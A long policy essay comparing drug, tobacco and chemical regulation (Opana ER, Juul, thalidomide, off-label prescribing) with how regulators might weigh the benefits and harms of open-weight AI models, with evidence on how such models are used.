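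After the change, people who abused the drug shifted markedly from snorting it to injecting it, which is more dangerous. In January 2015 Indiana health officials began investigating 11 HIV cases in a rural county that usually had fewer than five a year. By 21 April they had diagnosed HIV in 135 people, and most of the cases were linked to sharing syringes to inject the drug, according to *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015). *Factors associated with hospitalizations for co-occurring HIV and opioid-related diagnoses* gives a later count of 181. Among the infected people who injected drugs, the vast majority said Opana ER was their main drug, according to *Prescription opioid injection among young people who inject drugs in New York City*.

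In March 2017 the FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 8, with one abstention, that the benefits of reformulated Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks, as Scott (2017) reported in *FDA Advisory Committees Want Restrictions on Oxymorphone Hydrochloride ER*. According to Citeline's *Opana ER Looking At REMS*, some advisers wanted the drug off the market, while others thought strict limits on prescribing would be enough. In June the agency asked Endo to stop selling it, and by the FDA's account the company agreed in July. The FDA (2017) described the request as its first step to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse.

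The harm the agency cited in its announcement came from people injecting the drug. The agency did not claim that the tablets had stopped relieving pain, or that they had become more dangerous for patients who swallowed them as directed. If reviewers had considered only the labelled use, they would have had little reason to act.

Much was still uncertain. The virus spread because people shared syringes, and they might have shared them to inject another opioid. In its announcement, the FDA called the outbreak "associated with" injection of the reformulated drug, but did not estimate how many people the withdrawal would protect or how many would switch to something else. The National Academies warned in the same year that restricting prescription opioids could increase demand for heroin. But patients could use other opioid painkillers, so most would probably lose little from the withdrawal.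 That made the decision easier to defend without a precise estimate.

The case also shows why uses can be hard to judge separately. If the label had listed cancer pain and back pain as two indications, reviewers could not have attributed the outbreak to either one, because tablets prescribed for either could have reached the people who injected them. Shared harm here means expected harm that comes from a release as a whole and that nobody can assign to any one beneficial use. A reviewer who considers all uses together doesn't have to divide this harm between them.

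Open-weight models can cause shared harm too. A fraudster may download the same weights as a school or a hospital, and no particular school or hospital is responsible for his access. But the FDA had about five years of experience with the reformulated tablets before it acted, whereas a regulator would have to predict a model's misuse before release.

### The tobacco standard

Congress made the whole population part of the legal test for tobacco. No cigarette could pass a drug-style test of safety and effectiveness. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company seeking authorisation for a new kind of tobacco product, such as an e-cigarette, must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the risks and benefits to users and non-users together, including whether the product would make current tobacco users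 more or less likely to quit and other people more or less likely to start. An addictive and harmful product can therefore pass if it replaces enough smoking and attracts few new users.

The history of the e-cigarette brand Juul shows how much the result depends on who uses a product. In the US government's 2019 National Youth Tobacco Survey, 27.5 percent of high school students said they had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days, and 59 percent of those students named Juul as their usual brand. The FDA refused to authorise Juul's products in 2022 because it considered the company's toxicology data inadequate, but it rescinded the refusal in 2024 and resumed its review.

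In July 2025 the agency authorised the Juul device and its tobacco and menthol refills, concluding that the benefit to adult smokers who switched completely outweighed the risk to young people. That risk was much smaller by then. In the 2024 survey, 5.9 percent of middle and high school students had recently used e-cigarettes, and about one in eight of those had used Juul, or less than 1 percent of all students. Juul had also stopped selling its fruit and mint flavours. A reviewer who considered only adult smokers would have ignored the fall in teenage use.

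The FDA has been stricter with sweet-flavoured e-cigarettes. It has refused many applications because the companies had not shown that the extra help their flavours gave adult smokers, compared with tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, outweighed their appeal to young people. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside a lower court's ruling that the agency had unfairly changed its requirements. The FDA credits a sweet-flavoured product only with the switching from cigarettes that a tobacco-flavoured one would not have achieved. A similar review of an open-weight model would credit it only with what people could not do as well using earlier models.

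### One verdict per chemical or one per use

Opioids and e-cigarettes have few uses compared with a general-purpose model. An industrial chemical can have dozens, and officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have gone back and forth on whether to judge each use separately or all of them together, which is much the same choice that general-purpose models present.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA determines whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk under its "conditions of use", meaning the intended, known or reasonably foreseen ways of making, distributing, using and disposing of it. The agency at first judged each condition separately. In 2020 it found that methylene chloride, a solvent in some paint strippers, presented an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 conditions of use. In 2022 it replaced those findings with a single finding that the chemical presented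 an unreasonable risk, to which 52 of the 53 conditions contributed. The number rose because the agency had stopped assuming that workers always wore protective equipment.

A 2024 rule required a single determination for each chemical. In September 2025, under a new administration, the EPA proposed returning to separate determinations.

Supporters of a single verdict argue that a person may be exposed to a chemical at work, at home and in the air near a factory, and that the combined exposure may be dangerous even if each exposure alone is acceptable. Those who prefer separate verdicts, including many manufacturers, object that a single finding casts suspicion on uses where the agency found no problem. The choice also affects what states can regulate, because a finding that a use presents no unreasonable risk can stop them from restricting it.

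After reaching a single verdict on a chemical's risk, the EPA can still restrict some uses more than others. It may not consider costs or other non-risk factors when it reaches the verdict, but it must consider the chemical's benefits when it chooses restrictions. In 2024 it banned methylene chloride in consumer products and for most industrial uses, but allowed other uses, such as laboratory work, to continue with protections for workers. A company that hosts a model could similarly block some uses and permit others, but a developer who publishes the weights could not.

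### The EU's systemic-risk tier

The EU already has rules that apply to a model as a whole. The AI Act's high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, but its category of general-purpose models with systemic risk does not. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products and services built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

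The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on factors such as their test results and number of users.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before release.

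In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers may use to show that they comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. They must also look for other risks. So although the tier covers models regardless of their stated use, much of the assessment starts with named harms, as in a review of marginal risk.

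Publishing the weights does not exempt a model from the tier. The Act relieves developers of open-source models of some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Its preamble notes that compliance may be harder to ensure once such a model has been released. The code calls for safeguards that suit the developer's distribution plans and withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, which is hard to achieve with open weights because users have so far removed safeguards easily. People who fine-tune a downloaded copy usually take on none of these duties, because under the Commission's guidelines they generally become the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third as much computing as the original training.

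Like the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the tier does not require developers to show that a model has any benefit, and the Act gives no method for accepting a greater risk in return for a greater benefit. A large number of users counts towards designation because harm could then spread further. Under the tobacco standard, a large number of users can count for or against a product, depending on whether they are smokers who have switched to it or teenagers who have started using it. The EU's rules therefore offer a way to judge the risks of a whole model, but not its benefits, which a benefit-risk verdict would also need.

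### Who gains and who loses

Regulators can build their assessments of opioids and tobacco around a main use. Opioid reviewers start with trials of pain relief in a defined group of patients and then add the effects of misuse. Tobacco reviewers know that most of the effects depend on how many people smoke or vape. Reviewers of a general-purpose model would have to combine quicker programming, better tutoring, fraud and cyberattacks without a main use to start from. They could concentrate on the few uses that probably account for most of the benefit and harm, but they would need evidence to identify them. A small error in the estimated chance of a catastrophe could also outweigh all the benefits they had carefully measured.

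Even an accurate total would not show who gains and who loses. *Intoxication in Children From Opioids Prescribed to Family Members* (Finkelstein, Komjáthiné Szépligeti and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 people under 20 in Denmark who had gone to hospital or died because of opioid poisoning between 1995 and 2022 with 19,840 others of the same age and sex. It excluded anyone who had recently filled a prescription of their own for opioids or anti-inflammatory painkillers. Among those poisoned, 16.0 percent had a parent or sibling who had filled an opioid prescription in the previous three months, compared with 5.7 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences such as mental illness and substance problems, the odds of poisoning were 2.87 times as high (95% interval 2.45 to 3.38) when a relative had filled an opioid prescription as when no relative had filled one for either kind of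 painkiller. Among children under 13, the odds were 6.93 times as high.

Families that receive opioids may also differ from other families in ways the researchers could not adjust for. To reduce that problem, Finkelstein and colleagues also compared them with families that had filled prescriptions for anti-inflammatory painkillers, and the odds of poisoning were still 2.22 times as high. Differences between the families may explain some of that gap. If the estimate of 2.87 were entirely causal, relatives' prescriptions would account for roughly 210 of the 2,000 poisonings over 27 years.

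The 210 child poisonings might hardly change the net benefit when weighed against the pain relief of every Danish patient who took opioids in those years. But the children got none of that relief, and the youngest could not have agreed to the risk.

The same problem arises with AI models. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image gains nothing from the time programmers save with the model that made the image. If benefits and harms were simply added up, a few minutes saved by each of enough programmers would outweigh her injury.

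Concern for who bears the harm is not always a reason to refuse a release, because refusal also imposes losses on people who have done nothing wrong. The National Academies' committee wanted to reduce opioid addiction without denying the drugs to patients whose doctors prescribed them responsibly. Schools and small firms could similarly object if a regulator blocked a model because fraudsters might use it.

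Reviewers could at least report effects on users and on other people separately before weighing them, as the FDA's draft opioid framework does. They could also set a limit on serious harm to other people that applies however large the benefit to users. For a drug or an e-cigarette, regulators could use hospital records and surveys after approval to check whether the harm had exceeded the limit, and withdraw the product if it had. For an open-weight model, they would have to enforce the limit before release, when they have only forecasts of the harm.

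## Whether a stated use limits what people do with the product

A stated use gives reviewers something definite to judge, but their judgment is less useful if people then use the product for something else. Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label, for other diseases, patients or doses, yet the FDA's system of indications has remained workable for decades. Whether a stated use would also be useful for an AI model depends on what keeps doctors close to the approved uses, and on whether anything similar would influence people who download the model's weights.

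### Why doctors may depart from the label

The FDA regulates drugs and the companies that sell them, while the states regulate doctors and pharmacies. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for Congress, explains that a licensed doctor may therefore prescribe an approved drug for almost any purpose. In *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, the FDA tells patients that doctors generally may do this when they judge it medically appropriate, for instance because no drug is approved for the disease or the approved ones have failed.

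After the FDA revoked bevacizumab's breast cancer indication, doctors could still lawfully prescribe the drug to women with the disease. Many eye doctors use it for macular degeneration, a retinal disease that is not on its label. Bodie attributes this to the much higher price of Lucentis, the same manufacturer's drug for that disease.

Labels can also lag behind medical knowledge. A company may decide that adding a new use to the label would not repay the cost of the trials, especially if few patients have the disease. Patients who can already get a drug off-label have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Bodie cites a 2018 study that compared the labels of 43 cancer drugs with a reference work. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, consults this work when deciding what to pay for. Of the 451 uses accepted in the reference work, 56 percent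 were off-label, and the researchers rated 91 percent of those as well accepted.

### How much prescribing is off-label

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) made the best-known American estimate of off-label use in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*. They used a nationally representative 2001 survey that linked prescriptions to diagnoses, and looked at 160 commonly prescribed drugs. They classified each pairing of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support. About 21 percent of use was off-label, and 73 percent of that (95% interval 61 to 84), or roughly 15 percent of all use, had little or no scientific support.

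To find out whether off-label use harms patients, researchers need to know why doctors prescribed each drug, and American doctors do not have to write the reason on a prescription. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, got that information from an electronic record system in Quebec's primary care clinics. They followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. HMP Global Learning Network reports that 11.8 percent of the prescriptions were off-label, and that 80.9 percent of those lacked strong evidence.

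Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on drugs prescribed off-label and 12.5 on drugs prescribed according to the label. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the off-label rate was 1.44 times as high (interval 1.30 to 1.60). The excess was concentrated in uses without strong evidence, where the ratio was 1.54. For off-label uses with strong evidence, the ratio was 1.10 (interval 0.88 to 1.38), which is compatible with no extra risk or a moderate one.

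Part of the excess may reflect who gets drugs off-label. A commentator in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* pointed out that these patients are likely to be more vulnerable already, which may be why companies left them out of trials. Eguale and colleagues counted only harms, so their results do not show whether off-label use left patients better or worse off overall.

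A newer American estimate is higher, but it depends heavily on how off-label use is defined. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed about 1.6 million prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. They found that 25 percent were off-label if a prescription counted as on-label whenever the patient had any condition the drug was approved for, and 44 percent if that condition had to be the one linked to the prescription. Patients reported their own conditions, so an on-label prescription could look off-label if the patient left out a diagnosis such as depression.

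Blankart and Lichtenberg also found that 54 percent of prescriptions went to people with a condition that their database listed as a reason not to take the drug. This was slightly more common for on-label prescriptions than for off-label ones. A doctor can thus prescribe a drug for its approved use and still depart from the conditions under which the FDA judged the drug.

Individual drugs can differ greatly from the averages. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that at least 85 percent of American prescriptions for trazodone in 2019 were off-label. The FDA approved it for depression, but doctors often prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety. *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a pooled 56 percent of prescriptions in hospital wards for children and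 newborns were off-label or for unlicensed drugs.

The larger the off-label share, the more a verdict on the labelled use can mislead about the drug's overall effect. If 21 percent of a drug's use is off-label, the drug would do more harm than good overall only if the average off-label use did almost four times as much net harm as the average labelled use does good. If 85 percent is off-label, a net harm about a sixth as large as the benefit would be enough.

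Drugs with broadly useful effects seem to be used off-label most often. Kesselheim, Myers and colleagues (2012), in *The Prevalence and Cost of Unapproved Uses of Top-Selling Orphan Drugs*, studied four drugs for rare diseases among older people in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Off-label use made up 82.3 percent of all use of a lidocaine patch approved for nerve pain after shingles, compared with 38.7 percent for imatinib, which was approved for two cancers. The researchers suggest that once doctors had seen a drug relieve a common symptom such as pain in one disease, they were quick to try it in others. A general-purpose model is more like the patch, because anyone who has seen it summarise a contract can guess that it might summarise a medical record.

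### What keeps prescribing near the label

Drug companies may not promote off-label uses. Cephalon, the maker of the wakefulness drug modafinil, paid $425 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had promoted the drug for uses beyond narcolepsy. Companies also want to stay on good terms with the FDA because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, their profits depend on getting further drugs approved.

Limits on promotion affect only the seller, but patients also need a prescription from a doctor, who can be sued or lose their licence. *Off-Label Use*, a guide from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, says that doctors are judged by what similarly trained practitioners would do, not by what the manufacturer recommends. Liability therefore pushes doctors to follow their colleagues' practice, which may differ considerably from the label. French law also requires doctors to tell the patient that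 a prescription is off-label and to write this on the form, according to *New drug regulations in France*.

Kesselheim and colleagues' comparison of two state benefit programmes suggests that insurers can have a stronger effect. In May 2004, Pennsylvania's programme began requiring doctors to confirm that they were prescribing the lidocaine patch for its labelled use. Off-label use then fell substantially in Pennsylvania but kept rising in New Jersey, which had no such rule. The label was the same in both states, so it alone cannot explain the difference.

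However, insurers do not always follow the evidence. *Association of Supporting Trial Evidence and Reimbursement for Off-Label Use* (Herbrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021) examined requests to Swiss insurers to pay for off-label cancer drugs. For most of the 71 uses requested at least three times, insurers approved some requests and refused others.

### Thalidomide's return

The strictest control is restricted distribution, under which only registered people can prescribe, dispense or receive a drug. Thalidomide is the best-known example. Companies sold it as a sedative from the late 1950s, and by the time they withdrew it in 1961 and 1962 it had caused malformations, especially of the limbs, in about 10,000 children worldwide, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

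The FDA had never approved thalidomide as a sedative. Woodcock (1998), in *Supervisory Review of NDA 20-785*, recounts that FDA reviewers held up the application in 1960 because they were worried about nerve damage. Doctors later discovered that the drug worked against erythema nodosum leprosum, an inflammatory complication of leprosy. In one trial, skin lesions had disappeared after eight days in 75 percent of the courses of thalidomide, compared with about a quarter of the courses of aspirin. In July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for the skin symptoms of this complication.

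The approval came with a programme called the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (STEPS). Every doctor, pharmacist and patient had to enrol. Sexually active women who could become pregnant had to use two methods of contraception. They also needed a negative pregnancy test in the 24 hours before treatment and further tests during it. *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) reports that about 124,000 patients had registered by the end of 2004, including some 6,000 women who could become pregnant. Seventy-two of these women tested positive, but 69 of the results were false. Two of the other three had become pregnant before receiving the drug. The third, whose first test had been negative, was pregnant while taking it and later miscarried.

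STEPS enforced pregnancy prevention, but it did not limit doctors to the approved use. Between July 2001 and the end of 2004, more than 88 percent of thalidomide use was for cancer. *Recent clinical studies of the immunomodulatory drug (IMiD®) lenalidomide* notes that the leprosy complication was still the only approved use in the United States when the FDA was reviewing thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

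The FDA could let doctors choose which diseases to treat with thalidomide because the drug endangers a fetus whatever disease the mother has. Other dangers depend on the use, including blood clots, which contraception rules can't prevent. *Thalomid Prescribing Information* reproduces the later label, which covers myeloma and includes a boxed warning about clots in myeloma patients who take thalidomide with the steroid dexamethasone.

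Not every such programme works as well. *Ethical challenges of pregnancy prevention programs* (2008) reports that women taking the acne drug isotretinoin continued to become pregnant during the first full year of its programme, iPLEDGE.

### Which of these controls could apply to weights

Regulators could limit a model developer's advertising much as they limit a drug company's. For example, they could fine a developer for promoting an untested model as a diagnostic aid, whether or not the developer had published the weights. But people could still try a free model on a new task without seeing an advertisement for that use.

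People can use published model weights without a prescriber's approval. In a hospital or a bank, managers, professional rules and the threat of lawsuits can serve some of the same purpose. A private user can download the weights without giving a reason, and can be held liable for harm only if someone can identify him. There is usually no insurer either, because the weights are free. The closest equivalent is a company that rents out computing power, since the largest open models need more hardware than most people own. It could ask customers to confirm what they were using the model for, as Pennsylvania's programme asked doctors, but they could switch to a company that doesn't ask or run a smaller model at home.

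Restricted distribution works for closed models, as when Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners, but it is much harder to maintain once the weights leave the developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved, and within about two weeks someone had posted a copy for anyone to download. One leaked copy can supply everyone who wants the model, whereas a patient who gives away her thalidomide can share only the capsules she has.

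### Use restrictions in licences

Developers can also restrict use in the licence for the weights, but many do not. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, standard software licences that do not restrict what people use the product for. But Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable use policy that forbids purposes such as fraud and weapons development. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, also lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. These lists are more like a drug label's contraindications than its indication, because they permit everything they do not mention.

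The public evidence on compliance consists mostly of individual cases. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described a military tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta's policy forbade military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it could not switch the copy off. Stable Diffusion's licence forbade using the model to harass or defame people, but users retrained versions of it to make sexual images of real women.

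Such cases prove that some users ignore the restrictions, but not how many. Radley and colleagues could estimate a rate because doctors reported their diagnoses, whereas a developer receives no reports of how people use private copies. A lack of lawsuits would not show that users comply, since a developer can sue only people it can find. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled. If it does not, a developer would have to rely on a contract, which may not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

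Licences probably have the most influence on companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, but those companies are not the users most likely to commit fraud. Technical safeguards do not make up for this, because people who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards.

### Withdrawal and recall

A drug withdrawal works largely because patients use up what they have. After Endo stopped selling the reformulated Opana ER, each tablet someone took or injected left one fewer in circulation. Model weights do not run out, and people can keep copying them after a hosting site deletes the model, so developers have a reason to wait before publishing.

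Most people switch models when something better appears, so much of the use of a flawed model would fade without a recall. But someone who uses a model for fraud has no need to switch while it still works, and may prefer an old version if newer ones have stronger safeguards.

Regulators can also correct a mistake without withdrawing the drug. Bodie gives two examples of harm from off-label use: heart valve damage in people who took fenfluramine with phentermine to lose weight, and seizures in people who took tiagabine for depression. When the FDA learns of such a danger, it can change the label and warn doctors, who can then stop prescribing the drug for that purpose. A model developer can publish a warning or a corrected version, but cannot make people stop running the old one.

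### A weak anchor or strong institutions

One reading of the medical evidence is that a stated use is worth having even if it only weakly limits what people do. Estimates of the off-label share of prescriptions in doctors' offices range from about an eighth to more than a third. Much of this prescribing lacks good evidence, yet few people conclude that the FDA should stop tying approval to an indication. The label still states which use the company has tested and at what dose. A model developer could likewise state a few tested uses and accept that many people would go beyond them, since careful users would at least know which uses had been tested.

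Another reading is that the label matters because doctors, insurers and courts act on it. The lidocaine patch supports this, since its off-label use fell in Pennsylvania only when an insurer began to question it. Off-label statistics are also a poor guide to misuse, because they count decisions by trained people who are trying to help a patient. The people who injected Opana ER were not following a prescription, and a fraudster with a downloaded model is more like them than like a doctor who prescribes trazodone for insomnia.

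The evidence suggests that institutions do the most to keep use close to the label. The Quebec study still gives some support for stating uses that nobody enforces. The extra harm in that study was concentrated in uses without strong evidence, so telling people which uses have good evidence might prevent some harm. This would help a school choosing an AI tutor, but it would not deter a criminal.

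To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which the stated use stays the same while the institutions around it change. Drugs that move from prescription to over-the-counter sale for the same use would be good cases to study. If over-the-counter buyers followed the label about as closely as prescription patients had, that would suggest that the label has considerable influence by itself.

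Researchers could run a similar experiment with models. Several companies could host the same open model, some enforcing a list of permitted uses, some only displaying the list and some having no list. Researchers would compare how often people used the model for purposes not on the list. If people who only saw the list did this as often as people who had never seen it, a developer could expect that stating a use when publishing weights would have little effect. If they mostly kept to the list, the result would be less informative about an open release, because people planning to misuse the model could run it on their own computers and would not be in the study.

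## What is known about the uses and benefits of open-weight models

Prescription records show that doctors prescribe trazodone mostly for uses not listed on its label. Similar records for open-weight models could show who uses them and for what, which would give a reviewer a population and possible endpoints even if the developer had stated no use. The best data from 2025 and 2026 come from companies that host models, sites that distribute them, and published scientific papers. These data show a good deal about which models people choose but very little about how people benefit from using them.

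### What drug surveillance records

After approving a drug, the FDA collects reports of suspected side effects. Drug companies must submit these reports, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. A cluster of reports can reveal a danger that trials missed, but it can't show how often the side effect occurs, because many cases go unreported and the reports don't show how many people took the drug.

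To estimate rates, the FDA uses Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems that run the agency's queries on their own records. Those records link a patient's prescriptions to later diagnoses and hospital stays. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Analysts used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and did not find a higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. A later FDA study of Medicare patients, which adjusted for more of the differences between the groups, found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran but fewer strokes and deaths. Both analyses had a population to study, outcomes to measure and a drug to compare against.

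These records exist because people other than the patient are involved. A pharmacist dispenses the drug, an insurer pays for it and a hospital treats the bleeding. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on their own computer without anyone's help, and neither the question nor the answer has to leave the machine. People can still report incidents, as patients report side effects, but nobody would know how many users the model had. A fraud victim usually can't tell whether the fraudster used a model, or which one.

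### What hosting companies can see

Many people pay a company to run an open model for them, and that company can log which model they choose, when they use it and how much text they send. Much of the published data comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to dozens of such companies and to the developers of closed models.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Tokens are the word fragments in which companies measure and bill for text. The analysts worked for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They found that open models' share of tokens had grown to about a third by late 2025. Roleplay accounted for about 52 percent of the tokens that open models processed, and programming for another 15 to 20 percent. For Chinese open models,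 roleplay accounted for about 33 percent, and programming and technology together for 39 percent.

Aubakirova and colleagues relied on categories assigned by software that OpenRouter ran, and did not see the prompts themselves. The software was run on about 0.25 percent of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. It processed no more than the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Its roleplay category combined games, conversations with invented characters and adult content, which a reviewer might want to judge very differently from one another.

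A token count measures how much text a model processed, not whether the text was useful. A programmer who needs five attempts to get a working fix uses more tokens than one who gets it the first time. The count also doesn't show how many people benefit, because requests vary so much in length. Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens of input, whereas a question about a symptom might need 50. Aubakirova and colleagues take the continued use of new open models after their first weeks as a sign of genuine production use. Customers who keep paying for a model probably find it worthwhile, but this doesn't show whether they use it for legitimate work or for fraud.

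Hosts could learn more by surveying their customers, or by helping a school compare its pupils' results before and after it adopted a model. They can also investigate accounts that appear to be used for fraud. But they see only the requests that customers send them, and would need records from elsewhere to learn what happened after a request.

### Downloads and exposed servers

Download counts include models that people go on to run privately. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, between June 2020 and August 2025. The researchers, several of whom worked for Hugging Face, consider downloads a more reliable measure than OpenRouter's figures, because OpenRouter has a limited range of customers and its data favour models that people can't easily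 get elsewhere.

Raw download counts are misleading because software fetches some models automatically. For example, one popular program for running models downloads a small, outdated language model during its routine tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day, and their main comparisons included only downloads from each model's first year.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, which had been downloaded about 2 billion times by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. They warn that automated systems inflate the count, especially for small models, and that a company can download a model once and then run it for any number of customers. A download is therefore like a drug shipment of unknown size to an unknown buyer, and download counts measure neither use nor benefit.

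The same models can also rank differently by downloads than by tokens processed. In the year to November 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, while the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba processed 5.6 trillion. But Qwen had 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models that Lambert and Brand counted, so DeepSeek cannot have had more than about 210 million. The rankings probably differ because many of Qwen's downloads are of models that run on a laptop, while DeepSeek's best-known models are so large that most people have to pay a host to run them. Lambert and Brand find that the measures show the same broader trends, such as the rise of Chinese models since 2024.

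*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to observing private use. Ollama, a popular program for running models, does not require a password, and some common ways of installing it leave it open to the whole internet. Xu and colleagues scanned for such servers every day for a year, until February 2026, and requested a list of the models on each one. They found 152,137 addresses, including 16,059 on the last day. The median address appeared on only five days. The most common model was a version of SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

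Although the servers were unprotected, Xu and colleagues learned only which models people had installed. They did not collect prompts, so they could not tell what people used the models for, or whether they used them at all. The scan also missed every properly protected server, probably including those of most of the hospitals and banks whose use a reviewer would most like to know about.

### Estimates of money saved

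In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 and found that open models processed about 21 percent of tokens but brought in only 4 percent of revenue. Open models cost 87 percent less per token, on average, than closed models.

For each closed model that customers used in a given week, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. The open model Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75 percent on a test of postgraduate science, against 67 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at about a tenth of the price. Their median estimate of what customers would have saved by switching was 70.6 percent of all spending on OpenRouter. They applied that percentage to the whole market for this kind of access to language models, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025, and got $24.8 billion. MIT Sloan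 publicised the result as a possible saving of about $25 billion a year.

Nagle and Yue estimated that open models had already saved their users between $350 million and $1.23 billion. They calculated this by supposing that open models did not exist and that their users had to buy the cheapest closed model with scores at least as good. The figure is much smaller than the unrealized savings described above, partly because fewer people use open models and partly because some closed models are cheap too.

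The estimated saving of $24.8 billion is weak evidence for publishing more models, because it concerns open models that were already available and that customers had not chosen. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may have found it costly to switch, trusted familiar brands or been wary of foreign models. If those were good reasons, the real saving would be smaller. The estimate also assumes that the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter, which by their own estimates handles about 1 percent of the market or less.

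Both figures measure spending, so they are at best a partial measure of benefit. Some of what customers save is revenue that AI companies lose, and the figures would include savings by a fraudster who switched to a cheaper model. Both also compare open models with closed ones, so they do not show what a new open model would add to the existing open ones. But they leave out the benefits of privately run models, models that users have retrained, and any knowledge that spreads from open models to other developers. Nagle and Yue think these benefits could be larger than the savings they measured.

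Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) discloses that Meta, then a leading publisher of open models, commissioned a separate report from the foundation on the economic effects of such models.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that direct evidence of economic benefit from open-weight models is limited, and infers likely benefits from other kinds of openness. It cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 percent of national GDPs in the long run. This estimate is a reason to expect some benefit from open-weight models, but a poor guide to how much, because programmers can read open-source code and repair it line by line, which nobody can yet do with a model's weights.

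### Use in scientific research

Scientific papers are the one large public record in which users explain what they did with a model. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) searched 522,248 papers that cited any of 1,629 general-purpose models, and used language models to classify whether each paper had used the model or only mentioned it. Since 2019, 78 percent of the models that scientists adopted had been open. Models for analysing images, rather than chatbots, made up 62 percent of all use. Closed models had a smaller share but grew by 423 percent a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 24 percent for open ones.

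*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers only language models but has data up to June 2026. From 21 million articles, Dunivin identified 157,446 that reported using a language model as a research tool or studying one. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using an open one reached 44.0 percent in 2026, and half of those papers used Qwen. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0 to 8.6 percent of single-family papers in a year. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimated that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model. He concludes that many scientists are choosing good Chinese models that happen to be open, rather than turning to openness in general.

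Both studies measure use, but neither shows what the scientists would have done without open models or whether their results would have been worse. Trišović and colleagues report one rough indicator of quality. Papers that used a model ten times as large tended to appear in journals with an impact factor 0.9 points higher, and received about 1.2 times as many citations. But this is a correlation with model size, not openness, and it may arise because well-funded laboratories both use larger models and publish in better journals.

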